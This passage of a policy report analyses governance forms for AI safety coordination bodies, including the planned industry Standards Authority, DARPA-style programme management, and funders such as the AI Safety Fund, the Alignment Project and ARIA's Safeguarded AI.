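Consulting everyone builds trust but takes time. If an AI company offers ten institutes access to a model for two weeks, the institutes could spend most of the first week agreeing on the tests. A lead institute could choose the tests in an afternoon, but it might choose ones that suit its own government, which would give the others less reason to contribute. Provan and Kenis also describe burnout in shared networks. Members start out enthusiastic, but a few end up doing most of the work, and control gradually becomes centralised.

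A network has internal legitimacy when its members believe that working together is worthwhile, even with competitors. It has external legitimacy when funders, governments and the public see it as a real entity that someone can speak for. The two conflict because a director who spends the year meeting ministers has less time to settle quarrels among members, who may also resent losing their own contact with the ministers. In the wood-processing networks, the administrative organisations worked on whichever kind of legitimacy they had neglected only after a crisis.

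The conflict between flexibility and stability is unusually strong in AI testing. Models with new abilities need new tests, sometimes within weeks, but comparing this year's models with last year's requires the old tests to stay the same. Provan and Kenis recommend reviewing a network's procedures often and changing them when necessary, even if that is disruptive.

They also expect networks to change form in a predictable direction. As membership grows, shared governance can give way to a lead organisation or an administrative organisation, but a move back is unlikely. An administrative organisation is the hardest form to replace because it has formal rules and staff whose jobs depend on it. Founders who are unsure should therefore take more care over the charter of an administrative organisation than over the terms of a working group, which they can rewrite at the next meeting.

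### How good the evidence is

The best-known evidence for central coordination comes from a 1995 study, which predates the theory. Provan and Brinton Milward compared the networks of agencies that served people with severe mental illness in four American cities. They used surveys, interviews, documents and observation, and judged each network by how well its patients were doing, according to samples of patients, relatives and case managers. The most effective network coordinated services through one central agency. Dense direct links between agencies did not produce the same benefit.

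Four cities provide only weak evidence, especially since Provan and Milward thought that money, stability and the way the state controlled its funding also mattered. That leaves about as many explanations as cities. Provan and Kenis later emphasised stability, which was associated with better services even in networks short of resources. The study's outcome measure is the part most worth imitating, because patients and relatives could say whether anyone was better off. Counting meetings or agreements would have shown only how busy the agencies were. AI safety has no equally direct measure, because success often means that a disaster did not happen.

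Few studies have tested the theory. The systematic review *Modes of network governance revisited* (2023), by van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, started with 1,357 articles that cited the 2008 paper and kept 184 empirical studies of whole networks. Only six of them considered all four conditions, and the review calls the evidence on what explains the choice of form "small and primarily anecdotal". Kenis also co-wrote the 2008 paper, so one of the theory's originators shares this assessment.

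The prediction for administrative organisations was the best supported. Two studies supported it explicitly and one implicitly, while another had mixed results. One study partly contradicted the prediction for lead organisations, in a developing country where members' dependence on resources seemed to explain the difference. Among the 47 studies that examined effectiveness, success was more closely linked to lead and administrative organisations than to shared governance. This gives some support to central coordination, but 142 of the 184 studies looked at a network at only one time, so they cannot easily show whether a hub makes a network successful or successful networks can afford a hub. The studies also covered health and social work (68) more than professional, scientific and technical work (11).

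A designer can rely most on the point about size, because part of it is arithmetic. The distinction between "moderately low" and "moderately high" agreement is much less reliable, and few researchers have tried to measure it.

Van den Oord and colleagues also found many mixtures of the three forms. One of the most useful comes from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates the world's postal services. Its members set policy through a congress and standing committees, and a separate administrative organisation carries it out. A coordinating body for AI could divide the work in the same way, with members deciding what to measure and a permanent office organising the measurement.

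### How existing AI bodies fit

The International Network lies between shared governance and a lead organisation. It has ten members, counting the European Union as one, which is above the suggested limit for shared governance. The members are spread over several continents, which makes frequent meetings harder. Britain coordinates the network and also tests models through UK AISI, as a lead organisation would, but it cannot make decisions for the other members, and joint tests depend on members volunteering staff.

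Britain is an obvious choice because UK AISI has more money and testing experience than most of its partners. The theory suggests that the other members should watch whether the Network's priorities drift towards British ones. For example, a country worried about how models behave in its own languages might get little from a programme that concentrates on cyberattacks. The Network could reduce this risk by rotating the coordinator's role, but it would lose know-how at each handover.

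Canada's federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and two organisations lead its research. CIFAR, a Toronto research charity that has long organised groups of scholars from different universities, runs the independent research programme. The National Research Council, a government research organisation, leads projects on the government's own priorities. CIFAR works much like an administrative organisation for the academic side, although it existed long before the network and has other programmes. This arrangement saves the government from building a grant-making office, and academics may trust a charity they already know more readily than a ministry.

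India announced its institute in January 2025 with a "hub-and-spoke" design, in which universities, research institutions and private partners take on projects around a central hub. The term doesn't specify who governs the network. If the hub tests models itself and competes with the spokes for staff or money, it is a lead organisation. If it only chooses projects, distributes money and collects results, it is closer to an administrative organisation. A university should ask which role the hub will have before joining, because a lead organisation would also be a rival.

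### The Hassabis proposal and what became of it

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would be an administrative organisation for companies that compete fiercely. It began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis proposed an American standards body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. The body would probably get most of its money from industry, because it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

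The body would choose benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Companies would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would initially write the tests in consultation with the companies, then develop enough expertise to write some in secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security, and could coordinate a slowdown in development.

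Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the brokerage industry pays for FINRA, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and those who deal with the public must generally belong to it, so they cannot escape an unwelcome decision by resigning and carrying on as before.

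The idea quickly gained support. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among those who endorsed it. Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

That effort stalled. Li reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards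 body*. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to go ahead without government oversight.

The September plan differs from the July proposal in several ways:

| | July proposal | September plan |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Testing | Develops tests and eventually keeps some secret | In-house testing undecided |
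| Power over releases | Compulsory tests after a voluntary phase | Enforcement powers not set out |
| Coverage | Any model above the thresholds | Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round |

The planned Authority would also write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors and work out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice. Those promises are often vague, so clarifying them could be valuable even if the Authority never tests a model.

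Reports differ on how far the search for leaders had got by late September. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, as chief executive, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. Li gives a longer list, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but says the companies had not yet contacted everyone on it. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the American testing centre. Both know the subject well, but METR might one day need the Authority's certificate, and Christiano has a formal tie to OpenAI, which the Authority would judge.

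### What the theory predicts for the Authority

The four conditions favour different forms of governance. With only three founders, the companies could govern the network themselves, since they would have just three relationships to maintain and a separate office might seem excessive. The need for network-level skills favours an administrative organisation, because somebody has to write standards, assess auditors and deal with governments, and none of the three companies would want a competitor to do it. If the Authority later admits evaluators, auditors and more companies, its size will also favour a separate office.

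Agreement on goals is only moderate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that leading executives all wanted American leadership and rules aimed at a small group of very powerful models, but disagreed about the government's role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, while Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary tests. The founders can probably cooperate on technical standards for some time without settling this disagreement, but it will matter as soon as one of their models fails.

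On balance, an administrative organisation seems a sensible choice, at least for making the network effective. Provan and Kenis define effectiveness as results that members could not achieve alone, and deliberately leave open whose view of success should count. A design could satisfy the companies by giving them a shared rulebook and fewer duplicate tests, but fail the public if the Authority did not stop a dangerous release.

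In the theory, members also monitor the administrative organisation. That makes sense for wood-processing firms, whose office exists to serve them, but in an AI safety network it would mean that companies supervise the people who judge them. The federal overseer in the July proposal would have answered to someone other than the companies. The September plan has no equivalent.

Funding makes the problem worse. If three companies shared the cost equally, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. Thousands of firms fund FINRA and cannot easily leave, so no single firm has comparable influence. The Authority could protect itself by collecting several years' contributions in advance, or by requiring each founder to give long notice before it stops paying.

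Whether the Authority tests models itself affects its form of governance as well as its cost. If it only wrote standards and certified private evaluators, it would be a plain administrative organisation. If it also tested models, it would compete for staff with the evaluators whose certification it decides. A lead organisation has a similar conflict of interest when it divides a grant in which it wants a share. The Authority's tests might also duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's testing centre. Li reports that some members of the companies' working group want to add tests to those the centre already runs because they doubt that it has enough resources, but that they had not agreed on how to divide the work.

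Like any coordinating body, the Authority would still need a few staff who can judge outside work. They could repeat samples of other people's tests and leave full evaluations to the government centre and private organisations. The Authority would then learn from testing without becoming the evaluators' main competitor.

### Objections and replies

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would form an anti-competitive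 "moat".

Hassabis had already offered a partial answer. His proposal exempts models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, and reserves places on the board for independent experts and open-source representatives. The exemption spares small companies the cost of testing. It is less help to a company like Cohere, which may hope to reach the frontier later and would then have to follow rules that its largest competitors wrote while it was exempt. The reserved board seats would help if the people holding them could outvote the founders. The September plan had not settled how membership would work, so Gomez's objection still stands.

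Meta rejects common oversight. According to ETV Bharat, it believes each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Supporters of joint standards can reply that one company's accident may harm all the others. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* compares AI with the American nuclear industry after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December to improve safety, because the public had blamed all of them for one plant's failure. This shows that competitors can scrutinise one another when they share a reputation. But nuclear operators also had a government regulator, and the article credits a layered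 system that included outside oversight. The nuclear precedent therefore supports the July proposal better than the September plan.

Meta's absence would weaken the Authority considerably. If careful testing delays a release by a month, a company outside the system gains a month on the members, who will feel pressure to shorten the tests. Voluntary membership works best when customers, insurers or governments reward companies for joining, and the plan does not yet include such rewards.

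Other critics accept industry bodies but want them to have a smaller role. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. The companies can fairly answer that they asked for federal oversight first and the government declined to provide it. A voluntary body may then be better than none, provided that governments do not treat it as a reason to stop work on their own rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum shared this worry and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to respond to public concern.

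### Where the plan stood in December 2026

The founders hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it was apparently still a plan in early December. It is separate from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September, days after news of the Authority appeared. The Accord is a set of promises with no permanent organisation behind it. Signatories agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the monitoring, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for acting on the results. As Baker Botts points out, nothing formally enforces these promises, although President Trump called them "morally binding".

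Meta signed the Accord, which suggests that it objects less to outside auditors than to a common authority over them. Companies including Meta, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met administration officials in December to set dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and aims to hold its first board review by 31 January 2027.

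California may also limit what the Authority can decide. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, not companies, would set minimum standards and could order a dangerous model to shut down in an emergency. If the state adopts them, the Authority could still write more detailed technical rules, but companies would have to meet California's minimum whatever the Authority decided.

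A more immediate difficulty is the Accord's timetable. The Authority is supposed to certify auditors, but the companies have agreed to hire theirs before it is likely to have certified any. By the time it opens, each founder may already have chosen its own auditor and prefer to keep it.

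## Directing research in laboratories the body does not own

Researchers in a network still answer to their own employers, however the network is governed. A coordinating body can't order a professor to drop one idea and take up a better one, and it may not know which idea is better. But if it just funds the proposals it likes, it could end up with many good papers that nobody can combine into a working method. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has dealt with this problem since the 1960s, when it chose to fund research without running laboratories.

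### How DARPA's programme managers work

The US government founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. By 2009 about 100 programme managers were spending roughly $3 billion a year, or $30 million each. They were scientists and engineers on loan from universities and companies for three to five years. To start a project, a manager had to convince only the head of their office and the agency's director, according to *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, in Issues in Science and Technology.

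Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote that essay, also studied the managers' methods in detail in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010), which covers the agency's Microsystems Technology Office from 1992 to 2008. She followed four technologies that seemed likely to keep computer chips improving, including silicon mixed with germanium and chips that move data with light. She interviewed fifty people from DARPA, universities, start-ups and the large chip and computer companies. She also read archives, attended industry conferences and spent three hours watching a funded team at work. Many interviewees gave her their CVs, which let her check who had published or patented with whom.

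A manager began by looking for a theme. Military officers in the building explained what the armed forces needed, and managers visited bases to see for themselves. Each July, 20 to 30 leading scientists spent nearly a month with about 20 managers discussing which new research might help. Managers also called people together informally. In the mid-1990s, one who wanted to discuss carbon nanotubes phoned a chemist with a Nobel prize, who arrived two days later, and a specialist from Harvard joined them. Fuchs found no papers or patents linking the scientists at that meeting. A map based on co-authorship, like the one of AI safety described earlier, would miss this kind of contact.

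The managers then put small sums into promising work and watched the results. Jason Woo, a researcher at UCLA, showed one manager a chart of how an electrical property of silicon changed as he added germanium. The chart had only two data points, and the manager asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and received a small amount of money. The same manager called Bernard Meyerson at IBM, learned that his team was studying the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million. At that point the manager may have been the only person who knew what all the groups were doing.

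Once the groups had funding, DARPA made them present their work to one another at workshops. Companies could share trade secrets with the manager alone, but had to share everything else with the other groups. Leading scientists tend to guard their early results, so without this rule the groups would probably have learned much less about each other's work. Meyerson and Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded a start-up in the same field, never wrote a paper or filed a patent together, but they heard each other's results at the workshops.

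DARPA managers sometimes funded rival solutions to the same problem. One funded IBM to work on thick films of silicon and Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, to work on thin ones, and both succeeded. Another persuaded the director to fund six teams on a very risky project, arguing that if DARPA funded only four and they all failed, one of the other two might have succeeded. If each approach has a one-in-five chance of working and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* approaches works is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for four teams and 74 per cent for six. Extra teams help less if they all share an assumption, because they could all fail if it is wrong. A manager therefore gains more from choosing teams with different assumptions than from adding another team with the same ones.

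Someone also has to check that the teams' work will fit together. The manager of the light-based chip programme required every team to use a manufacturing process that ordinary chip factories could adopt, because otherwise a team might set a record with a device that nobody else could make. The manager never told companies whom to work with, but wrote the call for proposals so that they would need partners. DARPA also paid Lincoln Laboratory to help write such calls and map long-term needs. Fuchs's essay says that government-funded laboratories like Lincoln could not compete for the money themselves, but the rule must have had exceptions, since Lincoln was one of the rivals in the silicon-film case.

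DARPA tried not to fund anyone permanently. Its support gave other funders confidence, and one professor said that a National Science Foundation grant usually followed in a "second wave". After DARPA backed the silicon work, IBM started spending its own money, which the manager regarded as the tipping point.

DARPA's managers kept using these methods even after funding shifted sharply away from universities. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, cut the universities' share by nearly half. He introduced reviews, typically after six to nine months, at which DARPA could stop a project that had missed its targets. Many calls now required an established company to lead each team. Academics complained loudly, and some commentators pronounced DARPA dead. Fuchs found that the managers still sought out themes, backed several groups, held workshops and endorsed new ideas, but the workshops now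 brought together competing companies. One professor who had attended told her angrily that the companies were "all doing the same thing". Fuchs took a more favourable view, because no company could change the direction of the chip industry alone. Both could be right, since agreement helps when companies need parts that work together but can come too early if nobody yet knows which approach is best.

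### What the method needs

The managers relied on researchers for ideas, and one told Fuchs that he would never have proposed a programme if researchers had no ideas for meeting the challenge. A body that wants to steer research this way must therefore find a field with several credible approaches and hire managers who know it well enough to tell those approaches apart. The managers also need standing, because a Nobel laureate will not travel at two days' notice for an unknown administrator. Safety bodies will find such people hard to recruit because AI companies pay so well. Borrowing staff from the companies would help, but a manager who expects to return to Google in two years has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to fund a critic of Google's models.

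DARPA had an obvious customer in the armed forces. In her 2009 essay, Fuchs considered whether its method would transfer to energy research, where the government was setting up ARPA-E in imitation of DARPA. She thought the main difficulty was that nobody could speak for the country's energy needs as a general can speak for the army's. She suggested a separate council of people who understood the problem, alongside the scientists who might solve it. AI safety has some clear customers, such as a government testing team, which can say that it needs a way to tell when a model is hiding an ability. It is less clear who would use a theorem about idealised agents, and a manager funding that kind of work would have to rely more on scientific judgement.

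The finished technology also needs buyers. David Mowery, an economist who studies innovation, argued that military purchases gave DARPA's researchers an early market that civilian programmes would lack. Fuchs replied that DARPA had continued to do well in computing long after the government stopped being the main buyer. In 1960 customers bought only 1,790 mainframes and the government owned most computers, whereas by the 1990s the commercial industry was ahead of the military. She still thought some market was necessary, and that clean energy would not have one until governments put a price on carbon or set equivalent standards. Safety research has a similar problem. AI companies will probably adopt a method that makes their products more reliable, but they have less reason to adopt one that slows them down unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it.

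Finally, the managers needed freedom to act quickly and funding that did not depend on every project succeeding. Imitators sometimes copied the name without giving managers either. When Fuchs wrote her essay, ARPA-E had one programme manager, no director and about as much money as a single DARPA office.

### Why DARPA's success is hard to measure

Historians credit DARPA with a part in creating the internet, the personal computer and the laser. Many other organisations worked on all three, and nobody can know what would have happened without DARPA. Results also take so long that a manager who stays for four years will usually have left before anyone knows whether the programme worked.

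Fuchs's study explains how the managers worked, but it can't show how often they succeeded. Two of her four technologies had already reached mainstream production, and experts had identified the other two as possibly critical to the next decade of chips. A study of failed programmes might have found managers doing the same things. Fuchs called for research on technologies that never made the transition to industry or the military. Her interviewees also disagreed about who deserved the credit. Former officials stressed the manager's vision, while researchers said the ideas were theirs and DARPA had supplied money and legitimacy. She reconciles the two accounts by describing vision as the ability to recognise and combine other people's ideas, which is plausible but difficult to test.

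George Heilmeier, who became director of DARPA in 1975, made individual projects easier to judge by requiring every proposal to answer six questions, including what was new, what would count as success and how progress would be checked midway. A coordinating body for AI safety could easily do the same. It should also keep track of the proposals it rejects, because they are the closest thing it will have to a comparison group. Even then, average results could mislead, because if one project in thirty produces something like the internet, the programme is worth its cost even if the other 29 fail.

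### Building a detector and reading a genome

DARPA's approach suits problems where nobody yet knows the answer. Some large scientific projects instead have a fixed goal, and their main difficulty is dividing up the work.

ATLAS is one of the big detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN runs the accelerator that collides the particles, but the detector belongs to a collaboration of about 180 institutions and 3,000 scientific authors. The institutions and their national funders sign a memorandum of understanding that sets out what each will provide, much of it people and parts rather than cash. For one layer of the particle-tracking system, groups on several continents built more than 4,000 silicon modules, which all had to fit the same supports and send data to the same electronics.

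This works only if the members agree early on how their parts will connect. A group in Japan and another in Britain can make modules independently once they have fixed the dimensions, the power supply, the data format and the tests that each module must pass. Changing any of these later means asking everyone to redo their work. The collaboration therefore needs a central engineering team and years of planning before construction starts. It has little power to punish a late member, because the memorandum is not legally binding and no manager can dismiss a university. But members have strong reasons to deliver, because they all get access to the data, their scientists are listed as authors on the papers, and everyone would notice a missing part.

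The Human Genome Project (1990–2003) had the more repetitive task of determining the order of the three billion pairs of chemical letters in human DNA. Thousands of scientists at universities and research centres took part, mainly funded and coordinated by the US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler, who study how scientists collaborate, cite the project as a case where nobody knew at first how best to organise the work. John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre in Britain, remembered that "at first everyone did everything". His centre later hired specialists in sequencing machines, computing and other areas, and divided the work among them.

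The funders later concentrated sequencing in a few large centres, five of which produced most of the final sequence. By the late 1990s, sequencing had become closer to manufacturing than to experimental science. A large centre could buy machines in bulk, keep them running all day and train staff for one step of the process. The centres divided the genome largely by chromosome and worked to a common accuracy standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters. They also agreed to put new sequence online within a day so that others could use and check it. Competition from a private company, Celera, added pressure to speed up.

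Concentrating sequencing in larger groups required a mature technique, a measurable product and funders willing to stop paying smaller groups that could do the work, but at higher cost. It would have been a mistake ten years earlier, when a small group might still have found a better sequencing method.

| | DARPA programme | CERN detector | Genome sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Changes as ideas emerge | Fixed years ahead | Fixed and easy to count |
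| What joins the work together | A manager and workshops | Agreed connections between parts | A common accuracy standard |
| Who can drop a weak partner | The manager | Nobody, in practice | The funders |

AI safety work includes all three kinds. Research on how to make advanced AI systems trustworthy resembles a DARPA programme. A shared collection of tests could follow the detector model, with each institute writing the tasks it knows best in a common software format. Running the finished tests on every new model is more like sequencing, and two or three well-equipped centres might do it better than twenty small ones. Unlike human DNA, which did not change during the sequencing project, AI models improve every few months and can outgrow a test.

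### The cost of adding universities

Funders often like proposals that bring several institutions together because each can supply skills that the others lack, but these projects require extra coordination. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) mentions mismatched teaching calendars, different interpretations of the rules on human subjects, and disputes over who owns an invention. One scientist told Cummings and Kiesler that accounting rules and legal barriers prevented the team from moving a piece of equipment that a partner university needed for a joint project.

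In a 2005 study, Cummings and Kiesler tried to measure these difficulties in 62 projects that the National Science Foundation had funded in 1998 and 1999, through a programme for ambitious interdisciplinary research. They asked the researchers how they had coordinated their work and what it had produced, including new ideas, tools, trained students and benefits to people outside the project. Researchers reported fewer good outcomes from projects that spanned more universities, and had also done less to coordinate them. They reported about as many good outcomes from projects that spanned more disciplines as from the rest. Meeting in person seemed to help.

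The second, much larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), reports on 491 projects from the Foundation's Information Technology Research programme. The award description on Grantome, a database of research grants, shows a plan to start with a meeting of lead scientists, then run a survey and collect objective data. The two kinds of coordination that predicted success particularly well were a clear division of responsibility for tasks and the transfer of knowledge among the scientists, for instance when one group teaches another its methods. Projects with more universities did less coordinating and had fewer outcomes.

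They then tested whether the missing coordination could account for the poorer results, using a method called mediation analysis. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose projects at one university average ten outcomes and those at three universities average eight. The first group uses six coordination activities, the second uses four, and each activity goes with one extra outcome. The difference in coordination then accounts for

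(4 − 6) × 1 = −2 outcomes,

which is the whole gap. If we compare only projects with the same amount of coordination, the number of universities no longer matters. In the real data, too, insufficient coordination explained the negative relationship. This is encouraging for a coordinating body, because it suggests that working across universities is not harmful in itself, provided that somebody does the organising.

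The body should interpret this evidence cautiously. A good project leader may both hold more meetings and produce better science, in which case forcing a poor leader to hold meetings would achieve little. Success could also lead to more meetings, since people whose project is going well have more results to discuss. When the same scientist reports both the coordination and the outcomes, optimism may inflate both answers. Counts of outcomes can also give a major discovery the same weight as a minor piece of software.

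The choice of projects may also have affected the results. The National Academies' *Funding and Evaluation of Team Science* warns that reviewers could favour proposals simply because they involve many institutions. If so, some weaker proposals would have won funding because they had many partners, and would have done badly however well they were organised. Neither study can rule this out, because neither assigned universities to projects at random.

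Later work dealt with some of these problems. *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, which Cummings and Kiesler wrote with two colleagues, measured 549 research groups by their publications and citations instead of their own reports, comparing each group's record before the project with its record five to nine years after the start. Larger groups produced more, but each extra member added less when the group covered more institutions or disciplines. The finding about disciplines is less favourable than the one from 2005, perhaps because the harm appears mainly in large groups. A 2008 paper by Cummings and Kiesler found that people who had already worked together faced lower barriers to collaboration.

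The remedies cost little, so a funder can act on this evidence without being certain of the cause. It can ask applicants to write down who will do what and to justify including each institution. It can also pay for a few months of joint planning and for travel, and let the project leader move money between partners when plans change, all of which the National Academies discuss. Three partners who have worked together before are usually a better choice than eight who have just met.

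The National Academies describe an experiment at a leading university in which reviewers gave lower scores to very novel proposals and to those closest to their own field. Reminding reviewers beforehand why the funder wants new ideas might reduce the bias. This matters in AI safety, where there are few experts and many of them have strong views about which approach will work.

### The AI Safety Fund

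Three programmes show how funders have tried to steer AI safety research. The smallest is the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies of the Frontier Model Forum and charitable donors set up in late 2023. It started with over $10 million, about a third of what one DARPA manager had to spend each year. The donors included the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

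An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund, which put some distance between the companies and the researchers who might criticise their models. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*). An industry body now decides who receives grants for independent research on its own members' products. The fund's purpose has not changed, but a cautious researcher might hesitate to propose a study that could embarrass a funder. Giving an outside panel the final decision on grants would be a simple safeguard.

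The fund chooses fairly narrow subjects. A call that closed in January 2025 covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents (earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page). In December 2025 the Forum named a second group of grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on small projects on urgent bottlenecks. Grantees who test frontier models may have to spend part of their grants on computing time and model queries, some of it bought from the companies that funded them. Free access would cost the companies little and make the grants go further.

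The fund's best-known result suits this narrow approach. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes its support for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to test whether AI models could help someone do dangerous laboratory work on viruses. The test has 322 questions about practical problems that textbooks rarely cover. In 2025 expert virologists correctly answered about 22 per cent of the questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44 per cent of the whole test. AI companies and governments both wanted the answer, and one specialist group could do most of the work.

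### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund alignment research by outside groups. It began with £15 million, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called a meaningful addition to the field's funding. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Other supporters include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI institutes, and several charities.

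The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged around £450,000. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, due on 10 September 2025, and AI Security Institute's *How to apply* scheduled replies for a week later. Only shortlisted applicants had to write a full proposal, which spared the others a lot of work, although a week is not long to judge an unusual idea.

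The project can also give researchers cloud computing and credits for querying AI models, which allows experiments that most university departments couldn't afford. AISI's own alignment team can help shape a project and discuss it as it develops. That makes the team more like DARPA's managers than an ordinary grant office, which often hears little from a researcher between the award and the final report. But sixty projects are a lot for one team to follow closely. Workshops where grantees had to present unfinished work to each other would help, especially if AISI grouped people with rival approaches together.

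AISI leads the project with advice from an expert board, so the companies that fund it do not formally control the agenda. Two board members do have ties to AI companies: Sydney Levine is a scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Others, such as Yoshua Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, come from outside the companies. OpenAI's Mia Glaese welcomed the project because independent teams can test different assumptions, and a mixed board is more likely than a company to choose such teams. Company funding is less of a problem here than in an audit, because the grantees are not deciding whether OpenAI's latest model passes. It could still be hard to get a topic onto the agenda if no company wants it studied.

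In February 2026 the British government announced that a second round of grants would open that summer. By August AISI had closed applications and thought it unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Such changes are hard for universities to handle because a professor who hires a doctoral student needs money for three or four years, and a promising researcher who can't count on another round may take a job at an AI company instead. It is too early to judge the scientific results of the first grants fairly. If AISI's own testers or an AI company adopted a grantee's method, that would be a useful early sign of success.

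### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, borrows much of its design from DARPA, and its Safeguarded AI programme is the closest of the three to DARPA's way of working. David Dalrymple, its first programme director, set out to show that mathematical proof could make powerful AI safe enough for important jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme had £59 million and divided the work into technical areas. The aim of one was to build mathematical tools for describing a system and proving things about it, and the aim of another, Technical Area 2, was to develop AI systems that could use those tools. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised statement of the programme's aims, that the original plan of early 2024 was to demonstrate real economic value in business and safety-critical fields.

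In June 2025 ARIA looked for a single team to lead the next phase of Technical Area 2, with a budget of £18 million (DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025)). That was nearly a third of the programme's money, and about as much as 40 average Alignment Project grants. Funding one team avoids the coordination problems that Cummings and Kiesler measured, and the team can buy computing power on a larger scale than several small groups could. But it leaves ARIA with no rival approach to fall back on if the team's approach fails. ARIA planned to steer the team by agreeing technical milestones with it, asking for short quarterly reports on progress and spending, and holding quarterly events with the programme's other researchers.

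ARIA changed course before that phase was due to begin in early 2026. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved so quickly that building specialised AI systems no longer looked like the best use of the money. The agency decided instead to extend the mathematical tools so that the next generation of general AI models could use them. This also reduced the programme's need for computing power, because writing such tools takes much less than training models.

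A programme director's freedom is meant to allow decisions like dropping the £18 million project. A committee that had spent a year agreeing on the project might have gone ahead anyway. Any team that had prepared a bid did that work for nothing, but ARIA limited the damage elsewhere by keeping the contracts, funding and objectives of the existing tool-building groups unchanged, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Other funders could also change direction through new calls while honouring existing agreements, because outside groups will be slow to hire for a programme that might cancel their work halfway through.

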